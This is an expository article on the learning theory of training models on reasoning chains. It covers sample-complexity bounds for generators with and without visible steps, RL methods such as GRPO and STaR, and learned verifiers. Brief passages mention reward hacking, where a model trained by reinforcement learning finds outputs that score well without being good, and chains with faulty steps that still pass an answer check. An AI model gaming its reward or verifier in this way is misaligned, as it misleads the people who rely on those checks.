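# The theory of training on reasoning chains: learning verifiers and reinforcement learning for autoregressive models

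## Background: generating, checking and rewarding step-by-step reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps form a reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a trace. The model produces the chain one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. It then attempts problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

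Mathematical accounts of this training use computational learning theory, the study of how many examples and how much computing a learner needs to find a good rule. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the field in 1984. Its classical setting has inputs and labels but no intermediate steps. Reasoning chains complicate this setting because the training data may or may not include the steps, and because faulty steps can lead to a correct answer.

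### Writing a chain one token at a time

The parity of a sequence of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A person could find the parity of the five bits 1 0 1 1 0 by counting the ones or by keeping a running parity. To keep a running parity, they would copy the first bit, then for each further bit repeat the last result if the bit is 0 and flip it if the bit is 1.

| Step | Text before the step | Next bit | New token |
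|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10110 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10110 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10110 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10110 1101 | 0 | 1 |

The last token is the answer. There are three ones, so the parity is odd. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses chains of this kind as its main test case.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, give the general definition. Let Σ be a finite set of tokens. A next-token generator is a function f that takes any string of tokens and returns one token. Starting from a problem x, the procedure computes f(x), appends it to x, applies f to the longer string, and so on. After T rounds, the string holds the problem followed by a chain of T tokens. The first T − 1 count as intermediate steps and the last as the final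 answer. The procedure is called "autoregressive" because it feeds its outputs back in as inputs.

The definition uses the same f at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proposed an earlier model that allows a different predictor at each position. This makes some constructions easier, but the learner must then find T functions instead of one.

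Unlike f, a real language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding, which always emits the most probable token, turns the model into a generator in the sense above. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same problem can produce different chains.

Malach also distinguishes training, where the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens (teacher forcing), from use, where it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. If a generator errs at each step with probability 1%, independently of the other steps, a chain of five steps is free of errors about 95% of the time, but a chain of 500 steps is free of errors less than 1% of the time. Low error on single tokens is therefore a weak guarantee for long chains, so the theory has to bound the error of the whole chain or of its answer.

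### Learning from random samples

The standard model of learning has a class H of candidate functions and an unknown distribution over examples. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from this distribution, each with its correct label, and returns a function. The function's error is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from the same distribution. Since the sample may be unrepresentative, the learner only has to achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for this.

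Most results on reasoning chains also assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that some function in H is exactly right. The learner can then look for any function in H that makes no mistakes on the sample, since at least one must exist. If H is finite, a short argument shows that this strategy works.

1. Fix one function whose error is greater than ε. The probability that it labels m independent examples correctly is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
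2. H contains at most |H| such bad functions, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. That quantity is at most δ as soon as m ≥ (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε, with natural logarithms.

The union bound extends the argument from one bad function to all of them, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of a million functions, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives (13.8 + 4.6)/0.05, or 369 examples. For a class of a trillion functions, it gives 645. Squaring the number of functions less than doubles the number of examples needed, since the formula depends on |H| only through its logarithm.

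The argument holds whatever the functions compute. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove the bound this way for functions that check reasoning chains, and Joshi and colleagues state it, with an additional factor of 2, for functions that generate them. The argument does require the distribution to stay fixed. A function that is right on 95% of the examples from one source may be wrong on most examples from another, such as a model that changes its chains in response to a checker.

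### Classes with infinitely many functions

The bound gives no guarantee when H is infinite, as it is for neural networks with real-valued parameters. The relevant quantity is then the number of different ways the functions in H can label a given set of inputs. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way.

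Thresholds on a line are the usual example. Each function in this class has a cut-off a, and labels a number x as 1 if x is at least a and 0 otherwise. The class can give a single point either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off lies. For two points, no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. On ten points, the class produces only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of labellings for any class. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points when m is at least d, and this bound grows far more slowly than 2^m. With some further work, proofs for infinite classes replace |H| in the union bound with this count.

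Thresholds can be learned from few examples. Suppose the learner places its cut-off at the smallest example with label 1. It then errs only on numbers between the true cut-off and its own. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m examples falls in the strip of probability ε just above the true cut-off, which happens with probability at most e^(−εm). With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, 93 examples are enough.

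The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner in a harder game. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an input, hears its prediction, and then announces the true label. The adversary may choose any inputs and labels, provided that some function in H fits everything announced so far. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the adversary starts with the point 1/2 and announces the opposite of the learner's prediction. Either label leaves half the interval for the cut-off; a label of 0, for example, places it above 1/2. The adversary then moves to the midpoint of the remaining half and repeats the process. On the real line it can do this forever, so the class has unbounded Littlestone dimension even though its VC dimension is 1. With only 1,024 thresholds, the adversary could force just ten mistakes.

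The VC dimension is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is at most log₂|H|. For ordinary learning from random samples, the VC dimension is the relevant quantity. The adversary's game, which defines the Littlestone dimension, is relevant to reasoning chains because the input to each step depends on the outputs of earlier steps, somewhat as the adversary's next point depends on the game so far. The bounds of Joshi and colleagues involve both dimensions.

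### Answer keys, proof checkers and learned verifiers

Training on chains also requires some way to tell good ones from bad. The simplest verifier is an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with little else. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer, given in a required format, with the known one. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

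An answer key checks only the final answer, not the steps. Suppose the bits are 1 0 1 1 0 and the model writes the chain 1 0 1 0 1 instead of the correct 1 1 0 1 1. The second token is wrong. The third and fourth follow correctly from that wrong value, and the fifth contains another error that cancels the first. The final answer is therefore right, and the chain passes the check. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. A step reward would have penalized this chain at its second token.

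A formal proof checker examines every step of a proof, but the proof must be written in a formal language. In Lean, the most prominent of these systems, a mathematician writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference. The largest demonstration so far came on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge made it with Anthropic's model Claude and published about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Experts in number theory had to confirm,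 since software could not, that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

The remaining option is to learn the verifier from examples. Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as a function that reads a problem and a partial chain in ordinary language and outputs yes if the last step is a legitimate inference and no otherwise. Running it on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, finds the first faulty step if there is one. Such a verifier needs neither an answer key nor a formal language, but it can be wrong. DeepSeek-AI trained a model on 66,000 pairs of responses to score helpfulness. It did not use learned models to score mathematics or code, because it had observed that large-scale reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without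 being good.

Balcan and colleagues motivate their work by saying that language models are not good enough to solve complex problems formally and often struggle even to formalise them. Computer-checked AI proofs from 2026 have made that premise outdated. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that these include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which OpenAI formulated fully in Lean. Learned verifiers still matter when nobody has written the problem or its solution in formal language, which is the case for most of what people ask of reasoning models.

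### Prediction first, then reward

The first stage of training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make each token in the training text more probable given the tokens before it. The model assigns probability π_θ(y | x) to a whole chain y, answer included, on problem x. This is the product of the probabilities of the chain's tokens, so next-token prediction amounts to raising log π_θ(y | x) for the chains in the training data.

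In the second stage, the model generates the chains itself. It samples y for a problem x, and a verifier returns a reward r(x, y), typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The procedure then updates θ. When r comes from an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The theory papers mostly study three algorithms. In the formulas, η is a small step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

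- REINFORCE: θ ← θ + η · (r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where r̄ is the average reward.
- STaR: choose θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(y | x) over the sampled chains with r(x, y) = 1, then sample again.
- GRPO: θ ← θ + η · ∇[average over i of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − c, 1 + c) A_i) − β · KL], where A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation) within a group of chains for the same problem.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, dates from 1992. It raises the probability of chains that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others.

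STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model by next-token prediction on those of its own reasoning chains that reach correct answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a 6-billion-parameter language model and about ten worked examples. Their model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that other researchers had trained to give the answers directly. They assume that chains with correct answers are better than the rest. This is no more than plausible, because a blind guess on a five-option test is right one time in five, and whatever reasoning came before it then enters the training data.

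If rewards are 0 or 1 and r̄ is not subtracted, failed attempts contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient, as in STaR. At the start of a round, this gradient equals the STaR gradient multiplied by the model's overall success rate, so a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts takes steps a hundred times smaller with REINFORCE than with STaR at the same η.

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its ratio ρ_i compares the probability of chain i under the current parameters with its probability under the parameters that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in one update, and the KL term, with weight β, penalises drift away from a reference model. The central quantity is the score A_i, called the advantage. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 chains per problem. If one of the 16 is correct, its advantage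 is 3.87 and each incorrect chain gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the values are 1 and −1. Training therefore pushes strongly toward rare successes on hard problems and away from rare failures on easy ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some researchers regard the division by the standard deviation as a bias and propose dropping it.

DeepSeek-AI used this algorithm with an outcome reward to raise a base model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training at this stage used no human-written chains. The method remains in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes GRPO with the same right-or-wrong reward from a verifier.

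If all 16 chains fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. STaR has the same limitation, and Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, letting it write a chain that leads there, and training on the chain as if it had been written without the hint. Without such help, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the base model already produces occasionally. Theorists call the probability that the base model already gives to good answers or chains its coverage.

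### Expressivity, sample cost and computing cost

A model can fail at a task for reasons that call for different remedies. Perhaps no setting of its parameters computes the right function, which is a failure of expressivity. Perhaps some setting does, but the learner has too few examples to rule out many wrong ones. Or the data may be enough to identify a good function, but no feasible computation finds it.

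A single linear threshold cannot compute the parity of even two bits. But Malach proves that linear predictors can approximate any efficiently computable function if they may write intermediate tokens first, so a chain can add expressive power that a single step lacks. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, does not need a chain to represent parity. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a small, shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits.

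Suppose the task is to find which of 50 bits count towards the parity, from problems and answers alone. There are 2^50 possible subsets, and the finite-class bound with ε at 5% and δ at 1% shows that 786 examples are enough for a learner that considers only parities. Such a learner can also find the subset quickly, because each example is a linear equation in binary arithmetic and elimination solves the system. Researchers believe that gradient descent on a neural network, however, needs a number of examples and steps exponential in the number of bits. Tsilivis and colleagues draw fresh examples at every step, so the number of examples and the number of steps rise together in their experiments. They attribute the failure of next-token prediction to too few samples, not to too small a model.

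Joshi and colleagues illustrate the extreme case of this contrast with the class of all short programs. There are at most 2^1000 programs of exactly 1,000 bits, so about 14,000 examples would be enough to pick one with 5% error, however long the program takes to run. But no algorithm can carry out this search in general, because some programs never halt. Limiting the running time makes the search possible in principle, but it is still far too slow to be practical. Showing the learner the steps of the computation can make the search efficient. Joshi and colleagues prove this for one simple class of generators, which linear programming can learn from the steps but no efficient algorithm can learn without them, under a standard hardness assumption.

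## How many examples a generator needs when the steps are shown or hidden

Each training example contains a problem and either all T tokens that the unknown generator wrote for it (full-chain supervision) or only the last token (answer-only supervision). Joshi and colleagues test both kinds of learner on predicting the final token for a new problem from the same distribution. A learner with full chains can ignore the steps, so it never needs more examples than one with answers only. How many fewer it needs depends on the class of generators and on T.

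### One generator or T of them

Malach's model has a separate predictor for each of the T positions in a chain. If m(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn each predictor, then m(ε/T, δ/T) full chains are enough to learn the whole sequence. The learner trains each predictor separately to error ε/T, so by the union bound the probability that any of them errs is at most ε. For 5% error on a chain of 1,000 steps, each predictor can be wrong on at most one problem in 20,000. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so dividing ε by T multiplies that number by about T.

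Joshi and colleagues note that no learner can avoid this linear growth if the predictors at different positions are unrelated. In their model, though, every token of every chain carries information about the same fixed generator.

For a finite class F of generators, a bound of order log|F| on the number of examples holds whether the steps are shown or hidden, and it does not depend on the chain length T. Each generator determines one map from problems to answers, so the class yields at most |F| such maps, however long the chains are. The bound therefore shows no benefit from collecting the steps.

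### Answers only: the cost can grow with the chain

For infinite classes, the number of examples needed depends on whether the steps are shown. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of generators over two tokens. Joshi and colleagues prove that order T·d examples are enough with answers only, leaving aside the dependence on ε and δ. They also prove that some classes need this many by constructing, for every d and T, a class on which any learner with fewer than dT/2 such examples has an error of at least 25% with probability at least 80%. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, a learner needs at least 5,000 examples to avoid this, even though the problems in the construction are only 15 bits long.

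*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simpler class of generators that shows why the examples are needed. Each generator has an infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that sequence, the generator outputs the next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0.

This class has VC dimension 1. A generator can output 1 on two different strings only if both are beginnings of its sequence. The longer string then contains the bit that follows the shorter one, so every generator that outputs 1 on the longer string also outputs 1 on the shorter one.

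Now let T be 3, and suppose the unknown sequence starts with 0 0 0 b₁ b₂ b₃.

| Problem | First token | Second token | Third token (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b₁ |
| 00 | 0 | b₁ | b₂ |
| 000 | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |

The three answers are unrelated bits, so knowing two of them does not help with the third. For chains of length T there are T such problems, and the class of maps from problems to answers has VC dimension T. With full chains, a single example is enough here, because the chain for the problem 000 contains all three bits.

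### Full chains: counting behaviours on prefixes

Joshi and colleagues show that on the order of d·log T full chains are enough for any class of VC dimension d, again leaving aside ε and δ. Their learner returns any generator in the class that reproduces every token of every training chain. The proof bounds the number of ways generators can differ on the training set.

1. A generator reproduces a chain exactly when it outputs the right next token on T strings: the problem alone, the problem with one token of the chain, and so on up to the problem with T − 1 tokens.
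2. A training set of m chains contains mT such prefixes. Two generators that agree on all of these prefixes reproduce exactly the same training chains.
3. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (emT/d)^d patterns of outputs on mT strings.
4. This count replaces the number of functions in the union bound. Its logarithm is d·log(emT/d), so T enters only through its logarithm.

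With d = 10 and T = 1,000, the count falls below 2^m once m exceeds 153, so the class of whole-chain errors has VC dimension at most 153. For chains of a million steps, the bound is 260.

When the steps are hidden, it is unknown which prefixes matter, because different generators produce different intermediate strings on the way to an answer. Each problem has up to 2^T possible continuations. If the proof counts behaviours on all of them, 2^T replaces T in the formula, and the logarithm of 2^T is proportional to T. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, the resulting upper bound on the VC dimension is about 10,100.

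For some classes, the number of examples needed grows slowly with T even when the training data shows only final answers. If the class has Littlestone dimension L, order L·log T examples are enough. Joshi and colleagues prove this using the fact that a generator follows only one path through the tree of possible continuations. They join the trees for m problems into one tree of depth m(T + 1), and a version of Sauer's lemma for trees limits the number of different paths to (2em(T + 1)/L)^L. But a finite Littlestone dimension is a strong requirement, and neither thresholds on a line nor the class of bit sequences in the table meets it.

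### Linear thresholds: enough data but too much computation

The number of examples is only part of the difficulty of learning, as Joshi and colleagues show with linear threshold generators. Such a generator multiplies each of the last d bits by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. The weights are real numbers, but many choices of weights behave identically on d bits, so there are at most 2^(O(d²)) distinct generators. The finite-class bound then implies that order d² examples are enough when the learner sees only the answers, for chains of any length.

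With full chains, the learner can also find a suitable generator in polynomial time. Each of the mT prefixes gives one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. Because a full chain is just T labelled strings, other classes can also be learned quickly if a fast algorithm can fit a generator to labelled strings and the VC dimension is not too large.

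When the training data contains only answers, the learner doesn't see the intermediate bits, which depend on the weights it is trying to learn. Joshi and colleagues prove that if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn the class from answers to any constant error below 50%. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. Nobody has proved that they are hard to learn, but this follows from standard assumptions in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

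To prove this, they show that a single threshold generator can simulate a whole circuit, one step at a time, after a fixed rewriting of the input. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so the construction needs many of them. For a circuit with s gates, L layers and n inputs, it allows up to 2(s + 2)^L(n + 1) weights, or about 11 billion for 100 gates, four layers and 50 inputs. In October 2026, *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) reduced the overhead to a polynomial. Joshi and colleagues had pointed out that such an improvement would make it possible to prove the hardness result from weaker assumptions, such as the difficulty of learning circuits of logarithmic depth.

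A linear threshold generator sees only the last d bits, so it cannot carry out a computation that needs more than d bits of memory. Joshi and colleagues therefore construct another class that can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a given number of states. The number of examples needed to learn this class depends on the number of states, which corresponds to the length of a program, and at most weakly on the program's running time. A learner with full chains can find the right generator in time polynomial in that running time. This makes a restricted form of the search over short programs feasible, but someone has to supply the record of every step.

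### Full chains without the factor log T

In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues proved that full-chain learning does not need the factor log T, a question Joshi and colleagues had left open. For every class of finite VC dimension over two tokens, (c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) full chains are enough, where c depends on the class but not on T.

Hanneke and colleagues use a learner based on sample compression. It selects a few training examples from which it can rebuild a predictor that is right on the entire training set. The unselected examples act as a test that the predictor has passed, so a small selection implies a low error on new problems. They split each chain into T labelled strings and apply an existing compression method, which takes a majority vote of several generators. They choose these generators so that a few whole chains determine each one. The size of the selection then depends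 on the number of chains but not on their length T.

The constant c is roughly d·d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the VC dimension of the class after generators and strings swap roles. d* can be as large as 2^(d+1), which is 2,048 for d = 10. This is far more than the logarithm of any practical chain length, so the older bound with log T is better for such a class. For many natural classes, though, d* is about as large as d. For linear thresholds, a related compression method gives a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

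Hanneke and colleagues state their result for errors on the final token, although their learner reproduces the whole chain. The method extends from a two-token alphabet to any finite one, but the proof does not seem to extend to infinite alphabets.

### Almost any growth rate with answers only

Before April 2026, theorists knew of classes for which the number of examples needed when training shows only answers is linear in T, and of a condition that makes it at most logarithmic. Hanneke and colleagues show that almost every rate between constant and linear also occurs. For every non-decreasing rate r that satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), they construct a class whose answer-only VC dimension lies between r(T) and 2r(T).

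The construction restricts the class of bit sequences from the table by fixing a set of positions and allowing 1s only at those positions or at a shifted copy of them. The VC dimension then equals the largest number of allowed positions in any window of length T. Suppose the positions are the square numbers plus one (1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on). A window of length 100 contains at most 10 of them, and a window of length 10,000 at most 100. The number of examples this class needs when the steps are hidden therefore grows like the square root of T.

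In learning theory, a single number called a dimension often separates easy classes from hard ones, as the VC dimension does for ordinary learning. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no such dimension exists for sublinear growth in the number of examples needed when only answers are shown. Such a dimension would have to be finite exactly when this number grows more slowly than T, and all classes with the same finite dimension k would have to share a sublinear bound M(k, T). Given any such bounds, one can construct a sublinear rate that eventually exceeds each of them. Some class has this rate, so its dimension would have to be finite, but its rate would eventually exceed the bound for that dimension.

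Some conditions can still guarantee a particular rate. Hanneke and colleagues define an autoregressive tree dimension, which measures how much the possible chains for a single problem branch. If this dimension is finite, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most logarithmically. The dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, and for some classes it is finite when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

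### Learning one problem at a time

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops the assumption that problems come from a fixed distribution. It extends the adversarial game behind the Littlestone dimension to chains. In each round, the learner predicts the final token, and the adversary then reveals either the whole chain or only its final token.

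When the learner sees full chains, the best learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class of generators. The bound holds for any chain length and any alphabet. The learner keeps the set V of all generators that fit the chains seen so far. For each possible chain on a new problem, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the set of generators in V that would produce that chain. It then predicts the chain with the largest dimension.

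At most one chain can leave a remaining set with the same dimension as V. If two chains could, the adversary could start with the string after which they first differ. Whatever token the learner predicted next, the adversary could announce the other one and then force as many more mistakes as the dimension of V. The total number of mistakes would exceed that dimension by one, which contradicts its definition. Each wrong chain therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least 1, which can happen at most L times.

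With answers only, a learner makes at most on the order of L·log(LT) mistakes. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct classes that achieve essentially every natural rate between constant and logarithmic. One of their constructions also settles a question about learning from random samples by showing that, for some classes, the number of examples needed with answers only grows like L·log T.

A standard conversion turns the full-chain learner into one that learns from random samples and needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε chains, where L is the Littlestone dimension. This bound does not depend on T, even for infinite alphabets, but it gives no guarantee for the many classes where L is infinite.

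For linear thresholds, the number of mistakes is of order d² whether the learner sees the full chain or only the final answer. But if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no learner that sees only answers and runs in polynomial time per round can keep the number of mistakes polynomial. With full chains, a polynomial-time learner makes at most order d²·log d mistakes.

### The optimal rate for whole chains

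Learning to predict a single token from a class of VC dimension d takes order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, July 2026) proved that the same order of examples is enough to learn to write a whole chain, even when a chain with one wrong token counts as wrong. The alphabet may be infinite, and the chain may end after a fixed number of tokens or at an end-of-text token, as long as every generator in the class eventually stops.

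When the vocabulary has more than two tokens, the bound uses the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension instead of the VC dimension. The DS dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite collection of labellings such that, for every labelling in the collection and every input, another labelling in the collection differs only on that input. With two labels, such a collection must contain all possible labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. The bound is optimal in general, because learning from chains of length 1 is ordinary learning with many labels.

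Li found that running a generator for many steps can raise the DS dimension, using a class with dimension 2 for single tokens and at least 3 for whole chains. This rules out the natural proof, which would show that the dimension cannot rise. The actual proof uses a variant called the parity dimension, which never exceeds the DS dimension and does not increase with the length of the chain.

Li's learner is impractical because it has to build a new, usually enormous graph for every test problem. The graph has a node for every combination of chains that the class can produce on the training problems and the test problem together. The learner links combinations that differ on only one problem, gives each link a direction, and uses these directions to make its prediction.

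*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) obtained the optimal rate for two tokens with a much simpler method. Bagging trains a learner on several random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The paper's algorithm draws about log₂(2T/δ) resamples, finds one generator that fits all the chains in each, and has the generators vote on every token. For 99% confidence, chains of 1,000 steps require 18 generators, and chains of a million steps require 28.

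Voting helps because generators trained on different samples tend to fail at different steps. Li proved that a learner that returns a single consistent generator can need the factor log T in its number of examples, since one wrong step ruins the chain. But on most new problems, most of the generators are right at each step, so the vote can produce a correct chain even if every generator would have erred somewhere on its own. Altabaa and colleagues also show how to replace the voters with a single generator, using additional problems without chains or answers.

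For alphabets with more than two tokens, their bound uses the graph dimension, another extension of the VC dimension, and is optimal up to a factor of log|Σ|, which is about 17 (in base 2) for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With infinite alphabets, some learnable classes cannot be learned by any vote among finitely many generators. The algorithm also needs a procedure that finds a generator consistent with given chains. A fast procedure is known for linear thresholds but not for many other classes.

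The table compares the full-chain results. It omits the factor 1/ε and the terms for δ.

| Source | Full chains needed | Alphabet | What the proof guarantees | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | d · log T · log(1/ε) | Two tokens; any finite alphabet with a similar bound | Whole chain | Any generator that fits the chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues | d · d* · log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors | Finite | Whole chain | Compression with a majority vote |
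| Doron-Arad and colleagues | Littlestone dimension | Any | Whole chain | Online learner applied to a random sample |
| Li | DS dimension | Any | Whole chain | Graph of possible chains |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Graph dimension (d for two tokens) | Any; optimal for two tokens | Whole chain | Majority vote of about log(T/δ) generators |

### How much a chain reveals

These bounds depend on the size of the class and cover the worst case, so they are the same whether the chains are informative or empty. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures what the chains reveal about the answers. It compares the true function with a rival whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of the problems. A learner that sees only answers can reject the rival only on a problem where the two functions' answers differ. With full chains, it can also reject the rival when the answers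 agree but the steps differ, which may happen much more often.

For each rival, let p be the probability that it produces the same chain and answer as the true function on a random problem. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of −log p among all rivals. A rival matches the true function on all m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). By the union bound, (log|H| + log(1/δ))/I(ε) examples are enough to rule out every rival in a finite class H with probability at least 1 − δ.

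If every rival with more than 5% wrong answers produces a different chain on at least half of the problems, then I(ε) is at least 0.69. For a class of a million functions and 99% confidence, 27 examples with full chains are then enough, while the corresponding bound for examples with only answers is 369. The advantage disappears if the chains are unrelated to the answers, and a single example is enough if every chain fully describes the function.

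Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability is at least δ that some function with error at least ε fits all the data. They tested the theory in simulations with linear thresholds and with finite automata, simple machines that read a string while moving between a fixed number of states. For the automata, the chain was the list of states visited. The number of examples needed closely matched the predictions. But calculating I(ε) requires knowing the class, the distribution of problems and the true function, so the measure is more useful for explaining the value of chains than for predicting it on a new dataset.

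### Noisy chains, random generators and unfamiliar problems

In the realizable setting, I(ε) is at least ε, so chains never hurt. They can hurt when no function in the class reproduces the data, for example because human annotators made mistakes in the steps. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a function with perfect answers but none that gets any of the training chains right. All functions in the class then have the same error on whole chains, so a learner that minimises this error could pick any of them, while a learner that ignored the steps would succeed.

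Sampling raises a different difficulty because a sampled chain shows one random draw at each step instead of the only correct token. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (August 2026), Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel studied learners that estimate the probability that the final bit is 1. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

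At a fixed accuracy, the number of single-step examples needed no longer bounds the number of full chains needed, and the number of full chains no longer bounds the number of answers needed when the steps are hidden. Either ratio can exceed T/ε by any factor. General bounds hold again if the accuracies differ. The number of full chains needed for error ε is at most the number of single-step examples needed for error ε/T. The number of answers needed for error ε is at most of order (T/ε)(1 + m), where m is the number of full chains needed for an error smaller than ε by a constant factor.

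A logistic generator is the random counterpart of a linear threshold generator and turns the weighted sum of the last d bits into a probability. For chains of length d², Doron-Arad and colleagues show that about d/ε full chains are enough, whereas learning from answers alone takes about d²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. A fast algorithm can learn from full chains, but none can learn from answers alone if parity is hard to learn from noisy labels.

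Randomness also sharply increases some measures of complexity. According to *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (2026), the answer probabilities of logistic generators have a pseudo-dimension exponential in d for some chain lengths, whereas the deterministic class has VC dimension of order d² at most. The pseudo-dimension measures how freely a class can place probabilities above or below given cut-offs, even by tiny margins. A moderate number of examples may therefore still be enough for a low average error when the pseudo-dimension is high.

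The deterministic theory also allows only one correct chain for each problem. That makes a strict verifier easy to build from a generator, because a step is right exactly when the generator would have written it. This assumption suits yes-or-no questions with a fixed method of solution. But a theorem can have many valid proofs, and Hanneke and colleagues leave this case open. Training data from several people can also contain different chains for the same answers. *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* cites a result that chains from even a few such sources can make learning computationally hard.

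The bounds for random samples hold only for problems from the training distribution, so they give no guarantee for problems longer than those in the training set. The online results allow the problems to change, but they limit the total number of mistakes only when the learner receives the correct chain or answer after every prediction.

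## Learning a verifier from a fixed set of examples

If every problem has only one correct chain, a generator that writes that chain can also serve as a verifier. When a problem has several correct chains, or when there is no good generator, a verifier must learn from its own examples. Balcan and colleagues set three increasingly strong goals for such a verifier.

In this setting, Σ is a set of possible reasoning steps instead of single tokens. A step might be a sentence such as "suppose that √2 = a/b for integers a and b". A verifier has to be right about a step only if all earlier steps are correct, because anyone who runs it on a chain stops at the first step it rejects. The learner searches a class H of candidate verifiers, one of which, h*, is right about every step.

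A small example class from Balcan and colleagues makes the goals easier to compare. Suppose every step applies one of 20 axioms, only some of which are legitimate. For each set of axioms, H contains a verifier that accepts a step exactly when its axiom is in the set. H therefore has 2^20 verifiers, or about a million.

### Finding the first fault in chains from a fixed source

The weakest goal is simple verification. A fixed distribution D produces problems together with chains, some correct and some faulty. Each chain in the training set is labeled either as correct or with the position of its first faulty step. The learned verifier must reproduce this label on new chains from D. It errs if it accepts a faulty chain, rejects a correct one, or stops at the wrong step, and the probability of any of these errors must be at most ε.

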